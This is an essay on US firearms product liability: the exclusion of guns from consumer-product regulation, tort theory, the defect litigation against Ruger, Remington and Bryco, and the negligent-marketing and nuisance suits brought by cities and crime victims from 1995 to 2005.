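# Lawsuits, Legal Immunity and Safety Design in the Firearms Industry, and What the Record Suggests for AI Developers

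## Gun safety features and the law that governs them

For most of the twentieth century, the people who sued American gunmakers were mainly owners and bystanders who blamed their injuries on a badly made or badly designed gun. In the ten years before 2005, crime victims and city governments also sued, over guns that had worked as designed but that other people had used in crimes. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits over criminal or unlawful misuse of guns by others. Plaintiffs have since looked for cases that fit its exceptions. Supporters of liability argue that a maker who must pay for injuries will build safer guns. Opponents argue that the person holding the gun causes nearly all of the harm, and that juries should not redesign a lawful product. This history also matters to AI developers, because they too sell a product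 that people can use to cause harm and have begun to face lawsuits over it.

### Four kinds of harm

Most American gun deaths are deliberate. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Fowler, Vos and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists 24,516 gun suicides, 15,981 gun homicides and 542 unintentional gun deaths in 2023, in areas with about 91 percent of the US population. Unintentional gun injuries are far more common than unintentional gun deaths. Emergency departments treated about 44,000 a year between 2009 and 2017, according to figures compiled in *Regulating Guns as Products* (Cavataro, 2024). That number is rough because some hospitals record assaults as accidents and many minor wounds never reach a hospital.

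Guns fire unintentionally in two ways. Sometimes a fall, a knock or a failed part lets the firing pin move forward and ignite the cartridge without anyone touching the trigger. More often, someone pulls the trigger without meaning to fire. This mistake is easy to make with a semiautomatic pistol, because removing the magazine that holds the cartridges leaves any cartridge already in the chamber ready to fire. In the 2022 edition of *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, 20 percent of the unintentional deaths with known circumstances involved a person who wrongly thought the gun was unloaded. The 2014 edition, which covered 18 states, reports 11 of 132 deaths in a narrower category, in which the person thought the gun was empty because the magazine was out.

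Shootings by children and other unauthorized users overlap with these accidents. The CDC's *Unintentional Firearm Injury Deaths Among Children and Adolescents Aged 0–17 Years* identified 1,262 such deaths from 2003 to 2021. About 29 percent of the victims were five or younger, and two-thirds of the shooters were playing with the gun or showing it to someone.

No mechanical safety will stop a gun's owner from using it for suicide if they mean to fire it. A barrier could still help when the gun belongs to someone else in the household, because many attempts are impulsive. *Technologies of Violence* (Blocher and Buccafusco, 2025) cites interviews with 153 young people who survived near-lethal attempts, 24 percent of whom had decided less than five minutes beforehand.

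Design can also affect crimes committed with working guns. It can influence whether a thief can fire a stolen gun and whether a criminal can easily turn a legal pistol into an automatic weapon.

### What the features do

| Feature | How it works | Harm it might reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Drop safety | Any design that keeps a gun from firing when it falls or takes a knock | Firing with no trigger pull |
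| Firing-pin block | A small part obstructs the firing pin until a trigger pull moves it aside | Firing with no trigger pull |
| Loaded-chamber indicator | A visible or tactile sign shows that a round is ready to fire | Shootings by people who think the gun is empty |
| Magazine disconnect | The pistol cannot fire while its magazine is out | Shootings by people who think removing the magazine empties the gun |
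| Internal lock | A key or code immobilizes the mechanism | Use by children and thieves; some suicides |
| User authentication | The gun fires only for an authorized user, for example after a fingerprint match (a personalized or "smart" gun) | Use by children and thieves; some suicides |
| Resistance to conversion | The parts leave no easy place for a conversion device, an illegal add-on that makes a semiautomatic pistol fire automatically | Crimes with converted pistols |

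The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing agency of Congress, tried to estimate how many deaths two such devices would prevent. GAO (1991) reviewed the files on 107 accidental gun deaths from 1988 and 1989 in a random sample of counties and cities. Its staff counted a death as preventable by a child-proof safety, which locks the trigger automatically, if the shooter was under six. They counted it as preventable by a loading indicator if the file showed that the shooter believed the gun was empty. By these criteria, the child-proof safety would have prevented 8 percent of the deaths and the loading indicator 23 percent. GAO projected that the two devices together would have prevented about 458 of the 1,501 accidental gun deaths nationwide in 1988, give or take 89.

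This estimate is probably too high for the two devices, since it assumes that every gun in the country had them and that every shooter would have noticed and heeded the indicator. It is too low for safety features in general, because GAO did not count deaths from dropped guns as preventable. Neither device would have stopped those deaths, but a drop safety might have.

GAO also found clear breaches of good gun handling in 90 of the 107 cases, ten of which were games of Russian roulette. This supports opponents of liability, but careless handling and poor design can contribute to the same shooting. *Unintended shootings in a large metropolitan area* examined 216 cases between 1996 and 2000, of which 122 had enough detail to classify. Of those 122, 74 percent involved mishandling and 32 percent involved a deficiency in the gun's design, with some cases in both groups.

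New safety features have two other limits. Americans owned some 393 million guns in 2018, and guns last for decades, so changing new models leaves most guns in circulation unchanged. Some features also have drawbacks for people who buy a gun for self-defense. A pistol with a magazine disconnect cannot fire its chambered round while the owner is reloading, and an authentication system that fails leaves the owner without a working gun.

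### The gap in federal product-safety law

For most household products, a federal agency can weigh such trade-offs. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972 and gave it power to set safety standards, collect reports of defects and seek recalls, but excluded guns from its authority. *§ 2052. Definitions*, the part of the statute that defines a consumer product, does this indirectly by excluding any article subject to a particular excise tax, which applies only to guns and ammunition.

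Representative John Dingell, an ally of the National Rifle Association, wrote the exclusion, and a House committee adopted it by 19 votes to 13. Jonathan Bingham, a New York Democrat, offered an amendment to strike it. He displayed a toy gun on the House floor and pointed out that the new Commission could act on a defective pellet pistol but not on a real gun. The House rejected the amendment by voice vote.

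In 1974 a gun-control group petitioned the Commission to ban most handgun ammunition as a hazardous substance. The Commission refused, and a federal court ordered it to consider the request. In 1976 Congress barred the Commission from making any "ruling or order that restricts the manufacture or sale of firearms" or ammunition. The Commission even had to withdraw an old rule requiring ammunition boxes to carry a warning to keep them out of children's reach.

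Defenders of the exclusion feared that an agency with power over gun safety would use it to restrict guns, and the petition showed that some people wanted it to. Cavataro replies that the Commission itself had never proposed a ban, and that Congress could have let it regulate defects while forbidding it to regulate gun ownership. GAO recommended in 1991 that Congress give the Commission authority over the risk of injury from guns. GAO's web page for *Accidental Shootings* lists that recommendation as closed and not implemented. The index entry in govinfo's *Consumer Product Safety Act* lists bills from February and April 2026 that would remove the exclusion.

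The maker of an air rifle, a holster or a gun safe must therefore report a dangerous defect to the Commission, but a firearm maker need not. No federal agency sets safety-design standards for guns made in the United States or can order their recall. Blocher and Buccafusco note that licensed dealers must supply a storage or safety device with each handgun they sell, but that rule does not govern the gun's design. A few states set their own design standards.

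The industry also has a voluntary drop test. Its standards body, the Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute, calls for dropping a gun from four feet onto a one-inch rubber mat. The test is weak because people drop guns onto concrete and from greater heights, and a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. A federal court in North Dakota suggested in 2020 that passing the test does not defeat a claim of negligent design.

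### What a plaintiff has to prove

With no regulator, the main legal pressure on a gun's design comes from tort law, which lets people recover money for wrongful harm. Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the seller was careful. A design defect is a flaw that makes every unit built as designed unreasonably dangerous. Plaintiffs usually prove one by pointing to a safer alternative design, a feasible one that would have prevented or reduced the harm at acceptable cost. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as safety in the streets, and the plaintiffs are usually governments.

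A plaintiff must also prove causation. This requires showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that it followed from that conduct directly and foreseeably enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible, which is called proximate cause. A later act by someone else, such as a robbery, can prevent a finding of proximate cause.

Courts generally hold makers liable when a defect causes injury in ordinary use, and sometimes when a user misuses the product in a foreseeable way. They almost never do so for unforeseeable misuse or for a danger inherent in the product, such as a knife's sharpness. Plaintiffs therefore have the strongest case when a gun fires without anyone pulling the trigger. The outcome is less certain when a child finds a loaded pistol and fires it, which is foreseeable misuse. In suicides and crimes, the gun works as its maker intended,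 and the plaintiff must also show that the maker is liable despite the shooter's own decision to fire. The 2005 immunity law now also blocks most suits over crimes.

Some valid claims also fail or are never filed. A shot that hits no one rarely supports a lawsuit. Most states require plaintiffs to file within two to six years. If nobody else saw the gun go off, the maker can say that the user pulled the trigger, and the plaintiff has to prove otherwise.

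### Deterrence as arithmetic

Buyers want safe products, and that alone gives makers some reason to supply them. Manual safety switches appeared on guns in the 1880s and are now widespread, though no federal rule requires them. Blocher and Buccafusco give two reasons why demand can fall short. Buyers may misjudge a feature they have never used. Drivers who had never used rearview cameras, for example, greatly undervalued them, and federal regulators eventually required the cameras. Buyers may also give too little weight to harm to others, and the victim of an accidental shooting is often a child or a bystander.

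Liability is supposed to correct for this by charging the maker for the victim's loss. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a maker will add a feature when

*c* × *N* < *r* × *n* × *L* + *S*

Here *c* is the cost of the feature per gun, *N* is the number of guns, *n* is the number of injuries the feature prevents, and *L* is the average loss per injury. The share of those losses that the maker would otherwise expect to pay is *r*. *S* is the profit from any change in sales and is negative if the feature drives customers away.

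In an invented example, a feature costs $4 on each of 500,000 guns, or $2 million in all. It prevents five injuries that would have cost the victims $1 million each. In the last row, customers who dislike the feature buy 35,000 fewer guns, and the maker loses $100 of profit on each lost sale.

| Invented case | Liability avoided | Change in profit from sales | Cost of feature | Net result for the maker |
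|---|---|---|---|---|
| All victims recover in full | $5 million | 0 | $2 million | Gains $3 million, adds it |
| One victim in five recovers | $1 million | 0 | $2 million | Loses $1 million, leaves it off |
| The maker is immune | 0 | 0 | $2 million | Loses $2 million, leaves it off |
| All victims recover, but customers are angry | $5 million | −$3.5 million | $2 million | Loses $0.5 million, leaves it off |

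In the first three cases the feature prevents $5 million of harm for $2 million, so it is worth its cost whether or not the maker adds it. If sales don't change, the maker breaks even on the feature when victims recover 40 percent of their losses. A judgment-proof company, one too poor or too lightly insured to pay a court award, has much the same incentives as an immune one. The boycott case matters for guns in particular, because a maker that expects a cheap feature to drive away a modest share of its buyers can rationally refuse to add it even under full liability.

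Liability can also lead makers to add too many safety features. If juries award more than the true loss, or hold the maker liable for injuries that the feature would not have prevented, the same calculation favors features that cost buyers more than they save.

### Telling whether a lawsuit changed a design

When a gunmaker adds a feature after a lawsuit, the lawsuit may have had little to do with it. Timing is the easiest thing to check. If engineers began the redesign before anyone sued, the suit did not cause it, although earlier complaints could have.

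Internal documents such as minutes and engineering memos are better evidence because they can show why a company acted, but they are hard to get. Gunmakers do not publish the complaints they receive, and settlements often require confidentiality. Cavataro cites a consumer group's count of fifty settlements by the pistol maker Glock over eight years, all with confidentiality clauses.

Comparing gun makers that were sued with those that weren't helps separate the effect of a lawsuit from changes across the industry. If both groups added the same feature at the same time, a new state rule or a shift in what buyers wanted becomes a more likely explanation. But companies that read about verdicts against their rivals may redesign their guns for fear of being sued next. The two groups would then look alike even though liability did change the guns.

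The hardest part of judging what lawsuits achieved is ruling out other causes. Accidental gun deaths fell from 1,955 in 1980 to 1,501 in 1988 and 549 in 2021. Cavataro gives lawsuits part of the credit, as does a firearms-law textbook by Nicholas Johnson, David Kopel and colleagues, which argues that the cost of paying plaintiffs drove many defective guns off the market. But GAO listed several other possible reasons for the decline in the 1980s, including safety education, better storage and better trauma care. Shannon Frattaroli and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that the deaths had been falling since at least 1920, for reasons nobody understood, and that some of the apparent decline arose because officials had once recorded suicides as accidents. A national death count cannot isolate the effect of a lawsuit on one company's product. The guns themselves are better evidence, because they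 show which part the maker changed, in which model year and on which versions, and whether later models kept the change after the lawsuit ended.

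## Guns that fired when they should not: Ruger, Remington and Bryco

The 2005 immunity law still allows claims that a defect in the gun caused a shooting. Plaintiffs are strongest in these cases, so this is where lawsuits should be most likely to change gun designs. Juries blamed the mechanisms of guns from three American makers for serious injuries. Sturm, Ruger & Company redesigned its revolver after 20 years of production. Remington sold rifles with a disputed trigger for 58 years before replacing it in its best-known model. Bryco Arms, which made cheap pistols, filed for bankruptcy the day after a jury verdict.

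### Ruger's single-action revolvers

In 1953 Ruger began selling revolvers closely based on the Colt Peacemaker of 1873. They were single-action, meaning the user cocked the hammer with a thumb before pulling the trigger. When the hammer was all the way down on a loaded chamber, the firing pin touched both the hammer and the cartridge, so a light knock could fire the gun. William Ruger, the company's founder, compared carrying it that way to carrying a hand grenade. A user could pull the hammer back slightly to a "safety notch", but a hard drop or a hard pull on the trigger could make the notch fail. Careful users loaded five of the six chambers and left the hammer over the empty one. Ruger's booklets before 1972 mentioned this practice only as something many people preferred, and the company's service manager testified that he would load all six.

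Much of this history comes from a 1993 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which drew on depositions and securities filings. Rand (1996), in *Lawyers, Guns, and Money*, a study for two advocacy groups that opposed limits on lawsuits, reprinted it in full. Ruger recorded its first accident with its old revolver in 1956 and lost its first jury verdict, for $15,000, in 1964. By September 1981 the company had 190 reports of accidental firing for the 1.5 million old revolvers it had sold and 43 for its 4.4 million other guns, so the rate of reported accidental firings was about 13 times as high for the old revolvers. The company's lawyer, James Dorr, said the gun was safe when handled properly and that the accident rate was not bad.

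Ruger looked for a fix three times. While designing the original gun, William Ruger spent a few hours on a different firing pin and gave up. In the 1960s he assigned a designer to develop a safety device, then moved him within three months to a new revolver that the sales staff wanted. The third attempt followed the Gun Control Act of 1968, after which imported handguns had to pass a drop test. Ruger worried that the government would soon apply the test to American guns, and in 1969 the company tested its own revolver, which fired on the second try.

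The designer Larry Larson then found a solution. Ruger stopped making the old gun at the end of 1972 and introduced its "New Model" in January 1973. In the new revolver, the hammer cannot reach the firing pin by itself. Pulling the trigger raises a small steel piece, the transfer bar, into the gap, and the bar carries the hammer's blow to the pin. If the gun falls while nobody is pulling the trigger, the bar stays down and the blow does not reach the pin. Iver Johnson, another American maker, had introduced a very similar mechanism more than 75 years earlier.

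Ruger changed its design in anticipation of Congress extending the drop test to American guns, which never happened. Larson testified that "we were not trying to put a safety on the gun" and that he was only preparing for possible legislation. He had a reason to say so, because the company's defense in court was that nothing was wrong with the old gun. But the sequence of dates supports him, and Ruger's largest legal losses came after the redesign.

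Michael Day's case was the best known of those losses. Day bought a new Ruger revolver in June 1972. Eight weeks later he was unloading it in his pickup truck when it slipped. He grabbed for it and it fired, hitting him in the leg. In 1976 an Alaska jury awarded him $137,750 in compensation and $2,895,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. William Ruger had testified that the redesign cost about $199,000 and added $1.93 to the cost of each gun. The jury seems to have set the punitive damages by multiplying $1.93 by 1.5 million revolvers, which comes to exactly $2,895,000.

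In *Sturm, Ruger & Co., Inc. v. Day* (1979), the Supreme Court of Alaska held that jurors could reasonably find reckless indifference, because there was evidence that senior managers knew the notches could fail, knew of serious injuries and delayed a change. But the court found the punitive award excessive, capped it at $250,000 and ordered a new trial in which the jury could consider whether Day had been careless. After a rehearing in 1980, it raised the punitive damages to $500,000 and left only the division of fault for retrial. Justice Edmond Burke objected that the company would still keep most of what it had saved by not changing the gun.

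Day's suit cannot have caused the redesign, since Ruger had been selling the New Model for three years when the jury ruled. Lawsuits may have had more influence on how Ruger dealt with the old guns. Ruger began setting money aside for claims in 1979 and faced 60 suits by 1981. In 1982 it offered to fit a transfer bar to old revolvers free of charge. It also reported paying $2.6 million, or 23 percent of its net income, to settle 20 claims over them that year. That was close to what the Day jury had calculated it would have cost to put the safer mechanism in every old revolver from the start.

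Ruger refused to call the offer a recall. William Ruger testified that a recall "really is ostensibly to correct a defect and we weren't doing that." The company's advertisements described "a unique new improvement" and never mentioned that anyone had been hurt. When Winchester recalled a rifle in 1990 after a single nonfatal injury, its advertisement told owners in capital letters not to shoot the gun. By January 1993, owners had sent in 130,573 Ruger revolvers, or about 9 percent. Owners of unconverted Rugers continued to die. In 1993, one of the revolvers struck a truck's tailgate in New Mexico and killed Bernie Trujillo. In January 1996, the same gun killed his cousin Richard Jaramillo when he dropped it.

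### Remington's Walker trigger

Remington's problem was harder to see. In a bolt-action rifle, a part called the sear holds back the spring-loaded firing pin until the shooter pulls the trigger. In the trigger that Remington engineer Mike Walker designed in the 1940s, the sear rests on a small separate piece, the connector, which sits loosely against the trigger and moves with it. Critics say that dirt, wear or a poor fit can keep the connector from returning fully into place. The sear then has too little support, and the rifle may fire when someone releases the safety or works the bolt, even if nobody touches the trigger. An examiner may later find every part back in position and conclude that the rifle works.

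Remington first used this trigger in the Model 721 in 1948, then in 1962 put it in the Model 700, which became one of the country's most popular hunting rifles. Public Justice's *Remington Testing Failures* (2024), a plaintiffs'-side selection of Remington's internal papers, cites company tests from 1947 in which the firing pin could move forward as the bolt closed. DefenseReview's *CNBC Investigative Report Remington Under Fire Upshot*, an account of a 2010 television documentary, reports that in August 1948 Walker proposed a part that would keep the trigger from moving while the safety was on, at an estimated cost of 5.5 cents a gun. In 1968 a Remington misfired in tests by the magazine *Consumer Reports*, and Walker found the same condition when he took the rifle apart.

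Remington did recall one rifle with this trigger, the Model 600, in the late 1970s because of litigation. When its staff inspected the Model 600, a companion to the Model 700, they found that 74 percent of the rifles would fire when someone released the safety. Remington's product safety subcommittee then considered recalling the Model 700 as well. Remington estimated that at least 1 percent of the two million Model 700s made before 1975 could be "tricked" into firing by releasing the safety, according to the minutes of January 2, 1979, which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described in 2015.

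The subcommittee decided against a recall because Remington would have to gather two million guns to find 20,000, according to the memo quoted in CBS News' *A Deadly Flaw?*. The members also thought the firings owed more to misuse than to a defect, and noted that testers could trick many competitors' rifles in the same way. Instead, they recommended a public message on safe gun handling. Public Justice reports that a consulting firm, Hill & Knowlton, helped prepare the message for the industry's standards body.

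In 1981 a Remington field specialist, Fred Martin, urged the company to change the trigger mechanism on new rifles, at what he estimated was a cost of 32 cents per rifle. Remington kept the trigger connector, but in 1982 it removed a lock that held the bolt closed when the safety was on. The lock had forced owners to switch the safety off to unload. When Michael Lewy did this in his basement apartment, the rifle fired, and the bullet went through the ceiling into his mother's leg. After the change, owners could unload with the safety on, and reports of accidents fell. A company official insisted that Remington had made the change because of customer preference and that safety had nothing to do with it.

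Glenn Collins's rifle went off as he unloaded it on a hunting trip in Texas in December 1989, and surgeons had to amputate his foot. In May 1994 a jury awarded him $17 million, including $15 million in punitive damages. *BusinessWeek* reported that this was the first jury to see records of a Remington program, begun in 1981, to design a safer bolt-action rifle. Remington called those records proprietary and unrelated to the Model 700, but more than 20 judges had ordered it to hand them over. The two sides settled after the verdict, and a secrecy order kept the amount hidden.

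Remington's defense was stronger than these documents suggest. It won eight of its twelve jury trials between 1981 and 1994. NRA-ILA's *Remington Attacked by CNBC* (2010), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, relays the company's position that nobody, including the plaintiffs' experts, had ever made a properly maintained and unaltered rifle fire without a trigger pull. SIG Sauer has more recently defended its P320 pistol in a similar way. Many owners adjust their own triggers, and people who have just shot a relative have strong reasons to believe that the gun malfunctioned. Even so, the 1979 minutes are hard to reconcile with a claim that every firing was the user's fault, because the subcommittee was describing rifles that its own staff had examined.

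After the Collins verdict, Remington considered a recall again in the mid-1990s and, according to Public Justice, drafted a notice that it never sent. It then released a new rifle, the Model 710, with the same kind of connector. Remington did not introduce the X-Mark Pro, a trigger without a connector, for the Model 700 until 2006, 12 years after the verdict and 25 years after Martin's memo. It was still tracking complaints about accidental firing in 2004, so a link between the new trigger and the litigation is plausible, but no document in this record gives the company's reason.

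In 2013 owners filed a class action over the Walker trigger. While negotiating a settlement, Remington discovered that its new trigger, the X-Mark Pro, could also make a rifle fire without a trigger pull, because the assembly process could leave too much bonding material in it. This time Remington issued a voluntary recall, covering triggers made from May 2006 to April 2014. A company can admit an assembly mistake more easily than a design mistake, because correcting it doesn't imply that earlier rifles were defective.

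The class settlement, which the Eighth Circuit approved in *Pollard v. Remington Arms Co* (2018), covered an estimated 7.5 million guns made since 1948. Some owners could get a new trigger worth about $70, and others, mostly those with older models, could get a voucher for $10 or $12. The first round of notices brought in 2,327 claims, and the trial judge cancelled the approval hearing and ordered the parties to try harder to reach owners. After radio and social media advertising, a million emails and posters in 11,000 stores, claims reached 22,000, or 0.29 percent of the guns. Those claims would have been worth about $1.5 million even if every claimant had received a trigger, while the owners' lawyers received $12.5 million.

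Thirteen states and the District of Columbia supported the owners who objected to the settlement, and eleven other states supported it. The appeals judges thought owners might be happy with their rifles, unwilling to part with them or wary of revealing that they owned a gun. They also noted that most of the claims were too old to bring and that earlier juries had often sided with Remington. Both points are fair, but of the first 19,425 claimants, 2,666 reported an accidental firing and 788 reported an injury or property damage, and nearly all of the rifles were left unmodified.

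### Bryco's safety

Bryco Arms belonged to a group of small companies around Los Angeles, most of them run by the Jennings family and its associates, that sold millions of cheap handguns. Its Model 38 pistol often jammed. According to The Daily Beast's *A Shady Gun Company Cheated Death and Cashed In*, a 2020 investigation by the news site The Trace, the owner, Bruce Jennings, dealt with the jams by redesigning the gun so that nobody could unload it with the safety on. Anyone unloading the pistol therefore had to turn the safety off first, which left it ready to fire. Remington had removed a design with the same drawback from its rifles in 1982.

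In 1994 a family friend was trying to unload a Bryco pistol when it went off and hit seven-year-old Brandon Maxfield in the chin, paralyzing him from the neck down. He sued in 2001. The jury assigned 10 percent of the blame to Bryco, 35 percent to three distributors, including Jennings and his distribution company, and the rest to the pawnshop that sold the gun, the boy's parents and the man who fired it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Costa Mesa gun company files for bankruptcy*. The total award was $50.9 million, according to Murphy's *$50 Million Award in a California Gun Liability Case* (2003). Jennings and his companies owed about half. The Eleventh Circuit's *Brandon James Maxfield v. Janice K. Jennings* (2012) lists their share as $24,774,146.53, awarded on May 13, 2003.

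Jennings and his companies filed for bankruptcy the next day. In February 2002, while the suit was under way, Jennings had already arranged for one ex-wife to sign over a $3.9 million property to another. A bankruptcy court later found that he did this to keep the property from his creditors. Maxfield had to wait until 2012 for a ruling that the ex-wife who signed the deed could not use her own bankruptcy to escape the resulting debt.

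Maxfield, by then 17, tried to buy the factory to close it. The court had already sold Bryco to its former foreman, Paul Jimenez, for $150,000, but CBS News' *Teen Fails To Buy Gun Company* reports that the judge reopened the bidding because other buyers had not received proper notice. On August 12, 2004, Maxfield's supporters bid $505,000 and ran out of money. Jimenez won with $510,000. He had earned about $30,000 a year at Bryco and said he was using his life savings. The *New York Times* later found that a distributor owned by the ex-wife who had signed the deed had wired him $430,000 that day. Jennings's lawyer denied that his client had funded the transfer.

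Jimenez went on making pistols in the same plant under the name Jimenez Arms. Maxfield's attorney had the new guns tested, and several failed California's safety and performance standards. The state ordered the company to stop manufacturing, but Jimenez was already moving to Nevada, which had no such standards. The Trace called his pistols "conspicuously similar" to Bryco's. There is no sign that the verdict, one of the largest ever won against a gunmaker, improved the gun.

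### Why Ruger moved first

Ruger was the quickest of the three, though its redesign came 17 years after its first recorded accident. The price of the part does not explain the difference, since Ruger's fix cost $1.93 a gun, while Remington left out parts that its own employees priced at 5.5 cents and 32 cents. Remington was selling a little over 100,000 Model 700s a year in the early 1990s, so Martin's proposal, the better of the two at 32 cents a gun, would have cost about $32,000 a year. In 1985 the company paid $1.6 million to one injured man, enough to cover that part for about 50 years. On these figures, the threat of lawsuits should have led Remington to make the change, unless it expected to lose something else by doing so.

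Safer designs might have reduced sales. Shooters liked the Walker trigger for its light pull, and a Remington official called it one of the pillars of the rifle's design. Ruger had a similar worry and had kept the gap between hammer and firing pin as narrow as a paperclip so that its revolver would look authentic. Colt argued in court that a safety device would spoil the Old West image of its own single-action revolver, but a federal appeals court upheld $1.25 million in punitive damages against it. Ruger could add a transfer bar and keep the frontier look because the mechanism is inside the gun.

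Ruger's defect was also easy to test for, because anyone can drop a revolver and see whether it fires. By Remington's estimate, only one old Model 700 in a hundred would fire when it should not, and then only in certain conditions, so each complaint became an argument about what the shooter had done. This suggests that a clear pass-or-fail standard, even one the government only might adopt, can do more than contested lawsuits.

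The guns already sold were a much larger expense than the new part. Announcing that a new trigger is safer invites millions of owners to ask about the old one. Both companies guarded against this, Ruger by refusing to use the word "recall" and Remington by denying that the 1982 change had anything to do with safety. Neither company's papers contain an outright statement that it delayed a fix for fear of seeming to admit a defect, so that motive is an inference, but such a fear would have been reasonable. Courts commonly stop plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of a defect, but the federal rule covers only repairs made after the plaintiff's own injury. Someone hurt by an old rifle in 2010 could therefore point to the new trigger of 2006. Remington's program to design a safer rifle became evidence against it in the Collins trial.

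Ruger's history suggests that this fear is a stronger obstacle to warning existing owners than to improving new guns. The company could sell a safer revolver while insisting that nothing was wrong with the old one, but frankly telling the owners of 1.5 million old revolvers why they should send them in would have contradicted what it was saying in court.

Secret settlements made it cheaper for gun makers to delay fixing their guns. Ruger settled most of its cases, often on condition that the plaintiff keep the amount confidential, and from 1984 it stopped reporting settlement sums to securities regulators. In one Remington case, according to The Firearm Blog, the company won the jury's verdict and still paid the plaintiff $1.4 million, on terms that kept its internal documents secret, including a laboratory report. A company that has just won has little reason to pay so much unless it values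 the secrecy. Victims also benefit from these deals, because they get paid without the risk of a trial or an appeal. But the next plaintiff has to fight for the same documents again, and owners never learn that others have complained.

All of these pressures depend on the maker expecting to pay. Ruger had no debt and treated settlements as a cost of business, so each new claim reduced its profits. Jennings structured his businesses to shield himself from claims. He told federal inspectors that he had kept one dormant company open to "stack up" product-liability suits and would later put it into bankruptcy. His companies paid money out as rent to entities connected to his family, which left little profit for plaintiffs to collect.

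Jimenez ran his business in much the same way, owning the machinery himself and charging Jimenez Arms to lease it. In 2014 a Texas woman, Melinda Orr, died when her Jimenez pistol slipped out of its case, hit the ground and fired. Her family sued and settled. When Jimenez Arms filed for bankruptcy in February 2020, it still owed them $625,000 and listed assets of less than $34,000. In late April the federal firearms bureau gave Jimenez a license to make guns under a new company name, at a site within walking distance of the old factory.

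## The suits by cities and crime victims, 1995 to 2005

In January 1995, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 makers in a New York federal court. The guns had worked as intended, whereas the people who sued Ruger, Remington and Bryco said that a gun had gone off when it should not have. Cities began filing suits similar to the relatives' in 1998. Ordinary product law gave the relatives and cities little help, so their lawyers relied on two newer theories.

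### Negligent marketing and public nuisance

Negligent marketing is the claim that a maker sold or promoted its product without reasonable care to keep it from dangerous users. Gun makers sell to licensed distributors, who sell to licensed dealers. Some dealers let guns reach criminals, for example through straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun on behalf of another. The New York plaintiffs said that makers shipped more guns to states with weak gun laws, mostly in the Southeast, than those markets could absorb, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in stricter states such as New York. They also said that makers could have prevented this by using their contracts with distributors to limit sales to dealers with real shops, require training for clerks or restrict bulk purchases. The plaintiffs argued that the makers shared the blame for the shootings because they had taken none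 of these steps.

A public nuisance claim uses much the same facts but treats the illegal market itself as the harm, because that market makes the streets less safe for everyone. A city could then sue in its own name for what it spent on police, ambulances and jails, and could ask a judge to order the makers to change their conduct. The city also had less need to connect a particular gun to a particular shooting. In *City of Gary v. Smith & Wesson Corp.* (2003), the Indiana Supreme Court explained that nuisance law moves a cost from the public to whoever creates it, and a maker can then include the cost in its price or give up the activity. Liability for a missing safety feature has the same logic, except that the precaution in the nuisance suits is supervising dealers.

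Neither theory requires anything to be wrong with the gun. Several cities therefore added a claim directly about how makers design guns, arguing that a gun is defective if a child or a thief can fire it.

### Hamilton v. Accu-Tek

The 1995 case, *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, became the main test of negligent marketing. Judge Jack Weinstein dismissed the product-liability and fraud claims before trial, leaving only claims about how the makers sold their guns. Seven plaintiffs went to trial against 25 makers.

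Only one of the guns had been found. Stephen Fox, who was permanently disabled when a friend shot him, could not identify the maker of the gun. The friend did not remember how he got it, though other evidence suggested that he had bought it from the trunk of a car. Weinstein let the plaintiffs use market-share liability, a rule New York's highest court had adopted for DES, a drug that many companies sold in identical form and that injured people years later. Under that rule, the victim does not have to identify the seller, and each company pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market.

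In 1999 the jury found that 15 of the 25 makers had distributed their guns carelessly. It blamed nine of them for the deaths of two plaintiffs' relatives but awarded damages only to Fox and his mother. That award totaled $4 million, and the jury held three companies responsible.

| Company | Share of the national handgun market | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| American Arms | 0.23% | $9,000 |
| Beretta U.S.A. | 6.03% | $241,000 |
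| Taurus | 6.80% | $272,000 |

The three sums total $522,000, or 13 percent of the award, and nobody owed the rest. Even $522,000 was probably too much, because Weinstein had estimated that negligent marketing raised the risk by 33 percent but assessed damages as if it accounted for all of the risk. Cutting the three sums to 33 percent would have left Fox and his mother with about $172,000. The precedent threatened the makers more than the damages did, since thousands of other victims could have brought the same claim.

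A federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether the makers owed the victims a duty of care and whether market-share liability applied. The New York Court of Appeals, in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), unanimously answered no to both. People generally have no legal duty to control what others do, even when they could. Courts make exceptions for close relationships, such as between landlord and tenant, which limit the number of people who can sue. If the court had recognized a duty in this case, anyone shot with a handgun could have sued. A gun also typically passed through several sellers, and sometimes a thief, before it was used in a crime. The husband of Katina Johnstone, one of the original plaintiffs, was killed with a revolver that a burglar had apparently stolen from its lawful owner two weeks earlier. A stricter sales contract probably would not have prevented his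 death.

The court found the plaintiffs' evidence weak. Federal data for 1998 showed that 1.2 percent of dealers accounted for over 57 percent of the crime guns traced to active dealers. But the data could not show whether a dealer with many traced guns was breaking the law or simply sold a lot of guns. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which traces guns for the police, contacted makers during a trace but did not tell them the result. The plaintiffs' own police experts agreed that makers should not investigate trafficking, because doing so could disrupt criminal investigations and endanger undercover officers. The court left open that a maker might owe a duty if it kept supplying distributors it had reason to know were regularly selling into the trafficking market.

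The judges' objection to market-share liability seems to me hard to answer.

DES makers had all created the same risk by selling the same pill, so market share was a fair measure of blame. Gunmakers sold different products in different ways, so dividing damages by market share would have made a careful company with large sales owe more than a reckless one with small sales.

### What the cities asked for

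New Orleans sued in October 1998 and Chicago two weeks later. More than 30 cities and counties eventually filed suits modeled on the states' litigation against tobacco companies. Most wanted repayment of public costs and a court order. Chicago and the surrounding county demanded $433 million, according to The Washington Times (2004). The suits differed in whether they tried to change the gun or the way companies sold it.

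| Plaintiff | Complaint about the gun | Complaint about sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, 1998 | No device to stop unauthorized users | Not the main claim | Louisiana barred such suits retroactively in 1999, and its supreme court upheld the law in 2001 |
| Chicago, 1998 | Some models appealed to criminals | Makers oversupplied nearby areas and ignored bad dealers | Dismissed, 2004 |
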